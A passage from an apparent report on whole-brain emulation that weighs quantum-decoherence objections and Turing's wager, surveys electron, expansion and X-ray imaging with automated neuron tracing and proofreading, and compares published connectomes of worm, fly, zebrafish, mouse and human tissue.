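If each of a million ions in a neuron collides roughly once every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, a superposition of their states decoheres in 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Tegmark calculated 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules. He added that any better-protected quantum system in the brain would also decohere as soon as it interacted with neurons.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree with Tegmark about firing neurons but reply that he analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He assumed a superposition of positions at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas Orch OR needs atomic nuclei to be displaced only by about their own width, which is roughly ten million times smaller. In Tegmark's formula, a smaller separation means slower decoherence. With this and other changes, they calculate a much longer decoherence time, and they lengthen it further by assuming that ordered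 water and a gel of protein filaments shield the microtubules.

| Process | Estimated time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a firing and a resting neuron (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with ordered water and gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Neural activity (Tegmark) | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

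The longest estimates of decoherence time depend on shielding that Hagan and colleagues proposed but did not measure. They also argue that Tegmark's formula must be wrong because it predicts slower decoherence at higher temperatures, but *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistake in the Hameroff side's treatment of temperature.

Decoherence does not count against every quantum theory of mind. The physicist Henry Stapp's reply to Tegmark, which has the same title as Tegmark's paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), describes a theory in which thoughts influence the brain despite rapid decoherence. Sandberg and Bostrom say that no observation so far requires ideas of this kind.

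Recent experiments have concentrated on anaesthesia, because Orch OR implies that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites an experiment on microtubules in solution, in which energy absorbed from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along the protein, and 5.6 to 5.8 nanometres when an anaesthetic was present. Ma and Wang think ordinary hopping between molecules does not easily explain such energy transfer, but they caution that most of the evidence comes from outside living brains.

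In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats then took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. However, all the drug sessions came after the control sessions, and rats can develop a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But in four rats that never had the drug, the time to lose consciousness also rose by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions.

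Ma and Wang report that a study in mice broadly replicated the effect with other microtubule drugs. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, calls this a dramatic confirmation. It also cites slight resistance to anaesthesia in surgical patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy. Ma and Wang want larger, preregistered studies from independent laboratories.

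Even if the effect is real, it shows only that microtubules affect anaesthesia. Khan and colleagues did not measure any quantum process in the rats. Microtubules transport material inside neurons and help neurons change their connections, so a drug that stabilises them could alter a rat's response through ordinary chemistry, which a classical model could include.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If microtubules did perform quantum computation and each stored one quantum bit, an ordinary computer would need about 2^(10¹⁶) bits to emulate them, which is physically impossible. A large enough quantum computer might still be able to emulate them, although present scanning methods would not capture the necessary information. Only Penrose's further claim, that the collapse of the quantum state is not computable, would rule out emulation on every kind of computer.

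To make the quantum objection serious, experimenters would need to show that disrupting quantum states in living neurons, without changing their ordinary chemistry, changes spiking or behaviour. They would also need to show that no practical classical model with random numbers could reproduce the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation needs quantum computation, and the newer experiments give little reason to revise that judgement.

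### Turing's Wager

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a short program for a computer at Manchester that took in one number and returned another. According to *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017), he bet that nobody could work out the program's calculations from its inputs and outputs alone in less than a thousand years. Brains have far more inputs and process them in far more complicated ways, so working out their calculations should take even longer.

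The difficulty is the number of possible programs. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible programs that are only 300 bits long, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Many of those programs would do the same thing or nothing at all, but no computer could try them all.

Emulation avoids most of this search because investigators can examine the machine's internal parts. Suppose the 300-bit program has 30 parts of 10 bits each, and an investigator can test each part separately. Each part has 1,024 possible patterns, so there are at most 30,720 to try. Turing himself relied on examining the machine when he worked on Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. According to *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine*, the British had recovered several Enigma machines, so he could study how they worked.

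Thwaites and colleagues accept that measurements inside a brain narrow the search, but they consider a complete mathematical description far out of reach. One reason is that scientists have few equations for abilities such as recognising faces or understanding language. This makes it hard to describe those abilities directly, but if Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis about local rules holds, emulation needs equations only for neurons and synapses.

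The Wager therefore counts most against attempts to reconstruct a brain from behaviour alone, such as training a language model on someone's diary. It could still apply to emulation if researchers can neither measure important properties of neurons and synapses one at a time nor infer them reliably from structure. They would then have to fit millions of unknown values at once to the behaviour of the whole brain. Prinz, Bucher and Marder found that even with only three cells, very different values can produce almost the same result.

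## How brain tissue is imaged and its neurons traced

A wiring map has to show the thinnest fibres in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres (nm) across and the thinnest axons about 50 nm. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer together than about 250 nm, or about 550 nm along the line of sight, so a bundle of thin axons looks like a single blur. To follow every neuron, researchers usually want voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of an image stack) 10 to 20 nm wide. Most use electrons instead of light. Others swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve it, and a few are trying X-rays.

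### Electron microscopy

Technicians first pump a fixative through the animal's blood vessels to lock the proteins in place before the tissue decays. They then soak the brain in heavy metals such as osmium, which bind to membranes and dense clusters of protein. Metal atoms scatter electrons strongly, so the outlines of the cells stand out under an electron microscope. Stains used to penetrate large pieces of tissue unevenly. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that newer recipes can stain a whole mouse brain. Finally, technicians replace the water with liquid resin, which hardens into a block firm enough to cut.

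In serial sectioning, a diamond knife cuts the block into slices typically 30 to 100 nm thick. One team cut a piece of human cortex into 5,019 slices, mounted them on tape and spent a year imaging them, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. The FlyWire connectome of a fruit fly brain required about 7,062 slices, according to VentureBeat, and 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). That is about 3,000 images per slice. A transmission electron microscope sends electrons through the slice, while a scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam over its surface and collects the electrons that come back.

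Researchers can also image the exposed face of an intact block, remove a thin layer, and image the new face. A diamond knife inside the microscope removes 25 to 100 nm at a time, and an ion beam removes 5 to 20 nm. Thinner layers make fine axons easier to follow. Both methods destroy each layer as they remove it, so researchers can't image it again. Ion beams also lose energy as they cross a wide block and may mill it unevenly. In a newer approach, researchers cut slices up to 10,000 nm thick, which are much easier to handle than thinner ones, and then mill each slice down with a broad ion beam.

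A microscope with a single beam is slow. Manufacturers now sell scanning microscopes with 61 or 91 beams that work side by side. Zanichelli and colleagues give the 91-beam version a peak speed of 3.6 billion voxels a second, but only 100 to 200 million once they count downtime and changes of sample. Collins and colleagues compared the instruments that teams led by Yin, Shapson-Coe and Zheng used for large pieces of brain:

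| Team | Type of microscope | Voxel size (nm) | Tissue per microscope per month | Price per microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin (2020) | Transmission | 4 × 4 × 40 | 0.028 mm³ | $250,000 |
| Shapson-Coe (2024) | Scanning, 61 beams | 4 × 4 × 33 | 0.095 mm³ | $4 million |
| Zheng (2024) | Transmission, steered beam | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 0.3 mm³ (projected) | $500,000 |

Zheng's team saved time by steering the beam across nine neighbouring image tiles before moving the sample. They estimated that four such microscopes, running 65 percent of the time, would image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. That is about 0.2 mm³ a month per microscope, so the figure of 0.3 seems to allow for hardly any downtime. Even at the lower rate, these microscopes provide about 17 times as much imaging per dollar as the 61-beam one.

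Software then aligns the images. Slices stretch, fold and shrink, so it matches features in neighbouring images and warps the images until those features line up. Misalignment is one of the main causes of later tracing errors, although Zanichelli and colleagues cite methods that reduce it to as little as 0.06 percent of image pairs.

No alignment method can restore a lost slice. Suppose the slices are 40 nm thick and a 50 nm wide axon runs through them at 45 degrees. Because the knife cuts the axon at an angle, its outline in each image is about 70 nm long. The outline shifts by 40 nm from one image to the next, so the two outlines overlap and software can connect them. If a slice is missing, the outline shifts by 80 nm and the two no longer overlap. The second outline may land where a neighbouring axon was in the first image.

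A lost slice does this to every thin fibre that crosses it. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* that the MICrONS project, which imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, had to reconstruct the volume in separate pieces because sections were lost. By October 2025, nobody had traced neurons through even 1 mm of sliced tissue in all three dimensions, according to Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*.

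Electron microscopy shows all the membranes in a sample, along with structures inside the cells such as mitochondria and the small sacs that hold neurotransmitter. Researchers recognise synapses by their shape, but they cannot see which receptors or ion channels a membrane contains, and they often miss gap junctions, which are only about 2 nm wide. To locate particular molecules, they must also image the same tissue with a light microscope and match the two sets of images.

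### Expansion microscopy

In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in the ingredients of a water-absorbing gel and chemically attach the cells' proteins to the gel. Heat and detergents then loosen the tissue so that it no longer resists stretching. When they add water, the gel swells in every direction and moves the proteins farther apart. The effective resolution is the microscope's resolution divided by the swelling factor, so a fourfold expansion improves it from 250 nm to about 60 nm. Routine methods expand tissue 4 to 16 times in each direction.

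Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, were the first to trace all the neurites (axons and dendrites) in a block of mammalian brain this way. Their method, LICONN, uses two swelling gels and a third that holds the tissue open while they add the second. On average it expanded mouse tissue 15.4 times in each direction, or about 3,700 times in volume. A fluorescent dye that binds to nearly all proteins then made the cells visible. The effective resolution was about 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth.

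They imaged a block of mouse cortex measuring 396 × 109 × 22 micrometres (µm), just under 0.001 mm³, in 6.5 hours. They used a standard spinning-disc confocal microscope, which scans with about 300 points of light at once. It recorded 17 million voxels a second, well below the rate of a multi-beam electron microscope, but each voxel contained more than four times as much tissue as one of Shapson-Coe's. Running continuously, this microscope would image about 0.1 mm³ a month, roughly the same as the $4 million instrument.

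Collins and colleagues point out that there is not yet a high-throughput system for expansion microscopy, and that the gels can distort over long distances and tear when handled. Large brains also have to be cut into pieces before or after expansion, and any tissue lost at the cuts leaves gaps in the neurons that cross them.

Light microscopy has the great advantage that antibodies carrying coloured dyes can mark chosen molecules in the same images. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins found only at excitatory or only at inhibitory synapses, and found that about 90 percent of the inputs on 11 dendrites were excitatory and 10 percent inhibitory. They also located calcium channels and the NMDA receptor, which accounted for most of the complexity in the neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated. Another antibody marked gap junctions between astrocytes, which are support cells, but not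 the gap junctions between neurons, which a model of the neurons would need.

A microscope can show only a few colours at a time, and swelling the tissue destroys some of the sites that antibodies bind to. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the locations of two synaptic proteins from the general protein stain alone. It scored 0.92 at locating excitatory synapses, where 1 would mean no missed synapses and no false detections. This works because excitatory synapses have a distinctive shape. The researchers did not try it on inhibitory synapses, which are harder to recognise.

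### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through millimetres of tissue, so researchers can image a thick piece from many angles and compute its three-dimensional structure without slicing it, which would avoid the problem of lost slices. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work that imaged volumes of several cubic millimetres at resolutions approaching 30 nm, and other work from 2023 that showed individual synapses. Finer resolution requires a larger dose of radiation, which damages the sample. The method also needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and researchers must compete for time on the few that exist.

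The largest X-ray project, a consortium called SYNAPSE, plans to image an entire human brain at a resolution of 300 nm. It has reached a cubic millimetre a minute, more than 100,000 times as fast as the best electron microscope in the table. Almost all of that advantage comes from the coarser image. If the voxels are 300 nm wide, the rate is about 600 million voxels a second, only three to six times that of a 91-beam electron microscope. SYNAPSE will show where cells lie and where large bundles of fibres run, but it cannot show synapses, and the consortium does not plan to image them. One proposal is to expand the tissue before X-raying it, but this has not yet been done.

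### How software traces a neuron

In early projects, people traced neurons by hand, which took about 11 hours per neuron in one fly dataset. Software now does the first pass. One widely used method is the flood-filling network, which Google Research's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) presented and released as open-source code.

The program begins at a seed point inside a neuron. A neural network receives a small box of the image around that point, together with a record of the voxels already assigned to the cell, and estimates the probability that each voxel in the box belongs to the same cell. If the probability is high at one side of the box, the program moves the box in that direction and repeats the calculation. The traced region grows outward from the seed until it can extend no further, and the program then starts again from a new seed. Because each step uses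 the results of earlier ones, the network can often follow a fibre through a blurred patch.

Another common method estimates, for each pair of neighbouring voxels, whether they belong to the same cell, and then groups the voxels accordingly.

Both methods make split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two separate neurons. Merges usually do more damage, because they assign one cell's synapses to another and can build up until many cells are joined. A split leaves a loose end that someone can look for. Developers therefore often set the software to leave pieces separate when a connection is uncertain, and join them afterwards.

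Even rare errors add up over the length of an axon. If breaks occur at random at a rate of λ per millimetre, the probability that an axon of length L has none is

P = e^(−λL)

If the software makes one break per millimetre, a 5 mm axon has a chance of e^(−5), or about 0.7 percent, of staying whole. Cutting the error rate tenfold raises this to 61 percent. The software could make only about one break every 47 mm if nine out of ten such axons were to stay whole. Real breaks cluster around damaged slices and very thin stretches of axon, so they are not quite random, but the formula shows why a tracer that works well in a small block can fail across a brain.

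One error per millimetre is a realistic rate for people tracing axons. Tavakoli and colleagues asked two trained people to trace 37 stretches of axon in LICONN images and agree on the route. A separate label, hidden from the tracers, showed the correct route. The tracers took one wrong turn in 880 µm, or 1.1 errors per millimetre, though a rate based on a single error is very uncertain. On dendrites, they found 90 percent of the spines, the small knobs where most excitatory synapses sit.

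The researchers also ran a flood-filling network on a LICONN block from the hippocampus and compared the result with 99 hand-traced stretches of neurite. The first pass made no merge errors and 413 split errors. A second program joined fragments and reduced the splits to 31, still without merging any axons or dendrites, although it attached some spines to the wrong dendrite. Together, the network and the second program correctly reconstructed 92.8 percent of the hand-traced paths, which rose to 95.6 percent after people corrected the whole block.

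Tavakoli and colleagues describe the automatic result as comparable to the best from electron microscopy, but they compared it with published results rather than imaging the same tissue both ways. The block was also only 14 µm thick. It contained 18,268 pieces of axon totalling 342 mm, an average of about 19 µm each. This is good evidence that LICONN images are clear enough to trace, but weak evidence that an axon can be followed for several millimetres.

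### Joining the fragments

A break in a neuron's trace matters much less if software can recognise which fragments belong together. PATHFINDER, a system from Google and the Janelia Research Campus, uses shape to do this. It first divides the images into short segments of neurite, then generates many possible ways to join them. A separate neural network processes a much larger stretch of the neuron and scores how plausible each combined shape is. For example, two axons wrongly joined where they touch may form an X, an unusual shape for a single axon.

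In a sample of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER cut the error rate in tracing axons by about a factor of ten. Its developers calculated that a proofreader using it could check tissue up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the images were of high quality and that the gain still has to be confirmed on other datasets. The images came from thick slices milled with an ion beam, which lack many of the defects that make ordinary slices hard to trace.

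The nonprofit E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, each with a different tag that an antibody can recognise. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mix of harmless viruses, each carrying the gene for one version. Each neuron picks up a random selection of the viruses, and the proteins it makes spread through the cell and its branches. The combination of proteins acts as a barcode that researchers can read from any fragment of the cell, with 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible patterns.

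Park and colleagues tested PRISM on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. They expanded the tissue fivefold and stained it in seven rounds, washing out the antibodies after each, to label the 18 barcode proteins and five synaptic proteins. They used the synaptic proteins to find about 9 million synapses. While tracing, the software treated a change of barcode as the edge of a cell, which prevented it from merging separate cells. Afterwards it joined nearby fragments whose barcodes matched, even across gaps, some of them hundreds of micrometres wide.

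Together the two steps let software trace eight times as far before making an error. The same improvement would raise the chance of tracing the 5 mm axon without a break, at one break per millimetre originally, from 0.7 percent to about 54 percent. But the eightfold gain is relative to tracing the same neurons in a single colour, not to electron microscopy.

Two neurons are also more likely to share a barcode than if all patterns were equally common, because each protein appeared in only about 20 percent of cells. If the proteins are independent, two neurons agree on any one of them with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on all 18 with probability 0.68¹⁸, or about one in a thousand. That is low enough to choose among a few nearby fragments, but not to search a whole brain. Doubling the number of proteins, as Payne and colleagues suggest, would reduce the chance of a match to about one in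 a million.

Getting the barcodes into every neuron may be harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a leading virus delivered through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. The barcode proteins can also spread unevenly within a neuron, so the far end of an axon may seem to carry a different barcode from its cell body. PRISM's voxels, at 35 × 35 × 80 nm, are too coarse to trace every neurite in dense tissue. Payne and colleagues plan to combine the barcodes with a dense stain like LICONN's, which would also reveal cells without barcodes.

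### Proofreading

People still have to check the software's tracing. They look at each neuron in three dimensions, cut it where the software has merged two cells, and search for the missing continuation where a branch ends abruptly. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, attributes over 95 percent of the projected cost of mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopy to this work.

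The first version of FlyWire took about 33 person-years of proofreading, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). An early release contained 127,978 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, so at 2,000 working hours a year each neuron took about half an hour. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project expects to need about 35 proofreader-years for some 140,000 neurons in the larval zebrafish, or also about half an hour each. The fly and the zebrafish differ too much for a close comparison, but newer software has not obviously reduced the work per neuron.

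Mammalian neurons take far longer to correct because they are larger and branch more. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 40 hours to correct just the local part of one mouse pyramidal cell's axon, which would cost $400 at $10 an hour. Correcting about 1,500 cells in the MICrONS data took more than a million edits, or nearly 700 per cell. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) therefore presents proofread versions of only about 2 percent of its neurons, by Zanichelli and colleagues' count. In the human sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron, and the first release included 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000.

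Several recent programs automate part of the proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) describes one tested on the nervous system of a male fly. The program attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons that people had already corrected, which would have taken a proofreader four years. This raised the share of captured connections by only 1.3 percentage points, because most of the remaining fragments were small. The program also picked out the suggested corrections worth a person's time, which could have delivered 90 percent of the benefit for 20 percent of the effort.

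Collins and colleagues cite a program, RoboEM, that corrected errors about as accurately as human annotators at a four-hundredth of the cost. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4 percent cut in manual proofreading time. These figures come from different tissue and different starting points, so they are harder to compare and can't be multiplied together to get a total saving.

Past corrections can also train new software. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, collected 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data and used them to train a single model to fix both splits and merges. *SkNeXt enables topology-guided neuronal reconstruction from petabyte-scale microscopy data* (2026) proposes a different order of work, in which software draws each neuron as a thin skeleton, people correct the skeleton, and the software then fills in the full shape. A skeleton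 contains far less data than a solid model, and once corrected it keeps the neuron's pieces together when computers process parts of the image separately.

Google has also begun to train PATHFINDER on artificial neurons. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a generator, MoGen, that learned from 1,795 verified mouse axons to produce fragments that experts could not tell from real ones. When these fragments made up 10 percent of PATHFINDER's training data, its error rate fell by 4.4 percent, mostly because it wrongly merged fewer neurons. Januszewski and Rieger estimate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, proofreading would still take about 3,400 person-years, roughly 100 times as much as FlyWire.

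## The wiring diagrams obtained so far, from worm to human

Biologists have complete connectomes for only a few small animals, chiefly the worm and the fruit fly. The zebrafish maps are unfinished, and the largest maps from mice and humans cover about a cubic millimetre of cortex each. A connectome described as complete can include every neuron and still leave out more than half the synapses.

### The worm

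John White and colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986, after about 15 years of work. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team tried to trace neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory and, when that failed, used coloured pens on printed micrographs. The team counted roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. Later teams corrected some of their errors, which is one reason published totals for the worm differ.

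White's map is a composite of images from three adult hermaphrodites (the worm's egg-laying sex), one larva and one adult male. The team could combine them because the same neurons appear in nearly the same places in every worm.

Other groups have since mapped individual animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten maps of the worm's brain or its main tangle of nerve fibres, covering five stages of development. In 2019 Cook and colleagues published maps of the whole animal for both sexes, and estimated each synapse's strength from the number of consecutive slices it spanned. The male has about 80 extra neurons, mostly for mating.

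The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or some $5 million in all. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) lists two other kinds of animal with complete connectomes, sea squirts and comb jellies. Like the worm, these animals have only thousands of synapses.

### The fruit fly

In 2023 Winding and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of a newly hatched fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses. The main resource for the adult fly at that time was the "hemibrain", a 2020 map of about half of a female's central brain. It contains about 20,000 neurons that are not cut off at the edges of the imaged block, with 14 million synapses between them.

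The FlyWire map of a whole female fly brain followed in 2024. Dorkenwald and colleagues report 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. More than half of the neurons lie entirely within the brain's visual regions. To check the map's quality, proofreaders rechecked 826 finished neurons. The original versions scored 99.2 percent for agreement with the rechecked ones by volume.

The synapses are much less complete than the neurons. Software detected about 130 million in the same brain, but a synapse belongs in a wiring diagram only if both of its neurons are known. The sending side was on a proofread neuron in 93.7 percent of cases, the receiving side in only 44.7 percent. Most receiving sites are on fine twigs, and proofreaders had not reattached many of these to their neurons. If the two kinds of loss are independent, the share of synapses with both ends known is

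0.937 × 0.447 ≈ 0.42

or about 54 million, which agrees with the published total.

Missing synapses affect weak connections most. Suppose every synapse has a 42 percent chance of being in the map. Two neurons that share ten synapses will appear to share about four, and the chance of missing their connection altogether is 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4 percent. A connection with one synapse will be missing 58 percent of the time. Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore connections with fewer than five recorded synapses in most of their analyses, to exclude false detections. Under that rule, the ten-synapse connection would be excluded more than half the time. Real losses are also more clustered, because a lost twig takes all its synapses with it.

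FlyWire stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings. Other teams had mapped nerve cords, but from different flies, so researchers could match only some of the fibres that run between brain and cord. In 2026 two teams published maps in which the brain and cord were still connected through the neck.

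*Distributed control circuits* describes a female fruit fly, with 155,916 neurons that are at least roughly proofread. The work involved 155 people over about three and a half years, for a total of 38.6 person-years. The map lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system, which has about 9,400 neurons. Only 18 percent of the map's synapses have an identified cell on both sides, but the team could still trace pathways from sense organs to muscles and glands. They found that the strongest influences on the neurons controlling a body part usually come from sensors in the same part, and that longer pathways through the neck coordinate these local loops. A model of the brain alone would omit many of these loops.

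The other map, of a male, is the largest connectome of a whole brain so far. It has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Cell* paper, reports that the team ran seven ion-beam microscopes for 13 months and then spent about 44 person-years on proofreading. The proofreading took about half an hour per neuron, as in the two female maps.

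Software found 312 million receiving sites in the male fly, and 40.1 percent of the connections have both ends on proofread neurons. That leaves about 125 million usable synapses, more than twice the number in FlyWire. The gap does not mean that males have twice as many synapses, because the male map includes the nerve cord and the two teams used different microscopes and synapse detectors. Berg and colleagues suggest that connectome projects report the share of connections with both ends known as their standard measure of completeness. For emulation, this is a better measure than the number of neurons, since a model cannot use a synapse whose target is unknown.

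### The larval zebrafish

The larval zebrafish is the only common laboratory vertebrate with a brain small enough to image whole by electron microscopy. Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues imaged a seven-day-old fish and found 187,053 cell bodies, at least 116,000 of which they classify as neurons (*A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, 2025). The true number of neurons is probably higher, because the software did not attach an axon or dendrite to every cell body.

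The fish dataset has molecular labels that the fly maps lack. The fish carried genes that made many of its excitatory neurons glow in one colour and many of its inhibitory neurons in another. The team photographed the living fish under a light microscope, then matched about 41,000 of an estimated 58,000 labelled neurons to the same cells in the electron microscope images. For those cells, a modeller can use the measured label instead of guessing from a cell's appearance whether it is excitatory or inhibitory.

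The wiring diagram is far from finished. Software detected about 29.5 million synapses from axons to dendrites and another 9.5 million between axons, of which about 15 percent are probably false, but it traced no neuron completely. On average, it could trace the receiving side of a synapse to a cell body in just over 30 percent of cases and the sending side in fewer than 2 percent. Multiplying these two rates, as for FlyWire, suggests that both cells are known for only about 0.6 percent of the synapses.

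Petkova and colleagues have proofread about 1,500 cells, at 10 minutes to an hour each. Proofreading all 116,000 neurons at that pace would take 10 to 58 person-years, about as much as each of the adult fly maps took. That amount of work is feasible, and the dataset is open so that other laboratories can share the proofreading.

A second project, Fish Fire&Wire, recorded activity across the brain of a six-day-old fish while it behaved, and then mapped the wiring of the same fish's brain. Researchers will be able to look up both a neuron's activity and its connections. Janelia, which runs the project with Harvard and Google, says the map is not yet complete and doesn't say how much of it has been proofread. Outside laboratories can request draft versions if they agree not to submit papers on them before December 2027, so independent tests of how well the wiring predicts the activity may take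 a while to appear.

### Pieces of mouse and human cortex

The MICrONS map of a mouse's visual cortex has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, nearly ten times as many synapses as the finished part of FlyWire. It covers a cubic millimetre, only about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain. Many of the axons in this block come from cells outside it, so the map doesn't show which neurons they belong to.

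The next target for mice is 10 mm³, or between 2 and 3 percent of the brain. At the density of the MICrONS sample, that volume would contain about 1.2 million neurons and 5 billion synapses. When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2025, teams were working towards volumes of this size, but the largest densely reconstructed block of mammalian brain was still one cubic millimetre.

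The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published it in 2024, using tissue from the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. Neurons are much less densely packed in human cortex than in mouse cortex, so the map has far fewer of them than MICrONS.

Zanichelli and colleagues give two conflicting figures for the sample's share of the human brain, 0.00007 percent and 0.000001 percent. A human brain has a volume of 1.0 to 1.4 million mm³, so a cubic millimetre is between 0.00007 and 0.0001 percent of it, and the smaller figure is at least 70 times too low. By number of neurons, the share is about 0.00002 percent, because most human neurons are packed into the cerebellum.

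| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Share of the brain | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, composite (1986) | 302 | About 5,000 chemical, 600 gap junctions | Whole nervous system | Traced by hand |
| Fly larva (2023) | 3,016 | 548,000 | Whole brain | All neurons |
| Adult fly, FlyWire female (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million of 130 million detected | Whole brain | All neurons; 42% of synapses have both ends known |
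| Adult fly, female brain and cord (2026) | 155,916 | On the order of 100 million | Brain and cord without the lamina | Some neurons only roughly; 18% of synapses have both ends known |
| Adult fly, male (2026) | 166,700 | About 125 million of 312 million detected | Brain and cord | Nearly all neurons; 40% of synapses have both ends known |
| Larval zebrafish, Petkova (2025) | At least 116,000 | About 39 million detected | Nearly the whole brain, part of the spinal cord | About 1,500 cells |
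| Larval zebrafish, Fish Fire&Wire | About 140,000 | No published total | Whole brain | Under way |
| Mouse, MICrONS (2025) | About 120,000 | 523 million detected | About 0.2% | About 2% of neurons |
| Human, Shapson-Coe (2024) | About 16,000 | About 150 million detected | About 0.0001% | 104 neurons |

### How much wiring differs between individuals

Each of these maps, with few exceptions, was made from one animal. Whether it can represent the whole species depends on how much individuals differ. Individual worms differ little, although Witvliet and colleagues found in 2021 that some synapses vary even between genetically identical animals.

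The best measurements come from the fly. Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared FlyWire with the hemibrain. Since FlyWire includes both halves of the brain, this gave them three hemispheres from two flies. They matched cell types across the three, then checked whether a connection between two types in one hemisphere also existed in another.

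Only 53 percent of the hemibrain's connections were also found in FlyWire. Within the FlyWire brain, about 60 percent of the connections in one half were also found in the other, so most of the mismatch between the two flies also exists between the two halves of a single fly's brain. This mismatch probably comes more from chance events in development and errors in the maps than from differences in the flies' genes or experience.

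Strong connections recur across hemispheres far more reliably than weak ones. Schlegel and colleagues found that a connection with more than ten synapses in one hemisphere appeared in the others over 90 percent of the time. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42 percent chance of appearing in a given half of FlyWire. Connections with more than ten synapses make up only 16 percent of all connections but contain about 79 percent of the synapses.

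The number of synapses in a connection varies too. A connection with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had 29 in FlyWire on average, but a quarter of such connections had fewer than 13, and one in twenty had only one or two. To find out how much of this variation came from error, Schlegel and colleagues simulated the effect of lost twigs and faulty synapse detection. About 65 percent of the variation between the two halves of FlyWire fell within the range that error alone would produce. They advise researchers not to treat differences in strength of 30 percent or less as meaningful.

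Some differences are clearly real. The mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, had about 2,590 Kenyon cells (its most numerous neurons) on each side in FlyWire but 1,917 in the hemibrain. The largest group of these cells was almost twice as large in FlyWire, and each cell in it took input from about six types of smell neuron, compared with nearly nine in the hemibrain. The FlyWire fly may have had more Kenyon cells because it was poorly fed as a larva, since protein starvation is known to increase their number. The sexes also differ. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that just under 5 percent of neurons in the male's brain are specific to males or differ in form from the female's, and that 12 percent are wired differently.

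The strong connections are mostly the same from fly to fly, so a model built from one fly's map should be a reasonable model of others. That is fairly encouraging for a species-generic emulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect FlyWire to be useful for studying any normal fly of the species.

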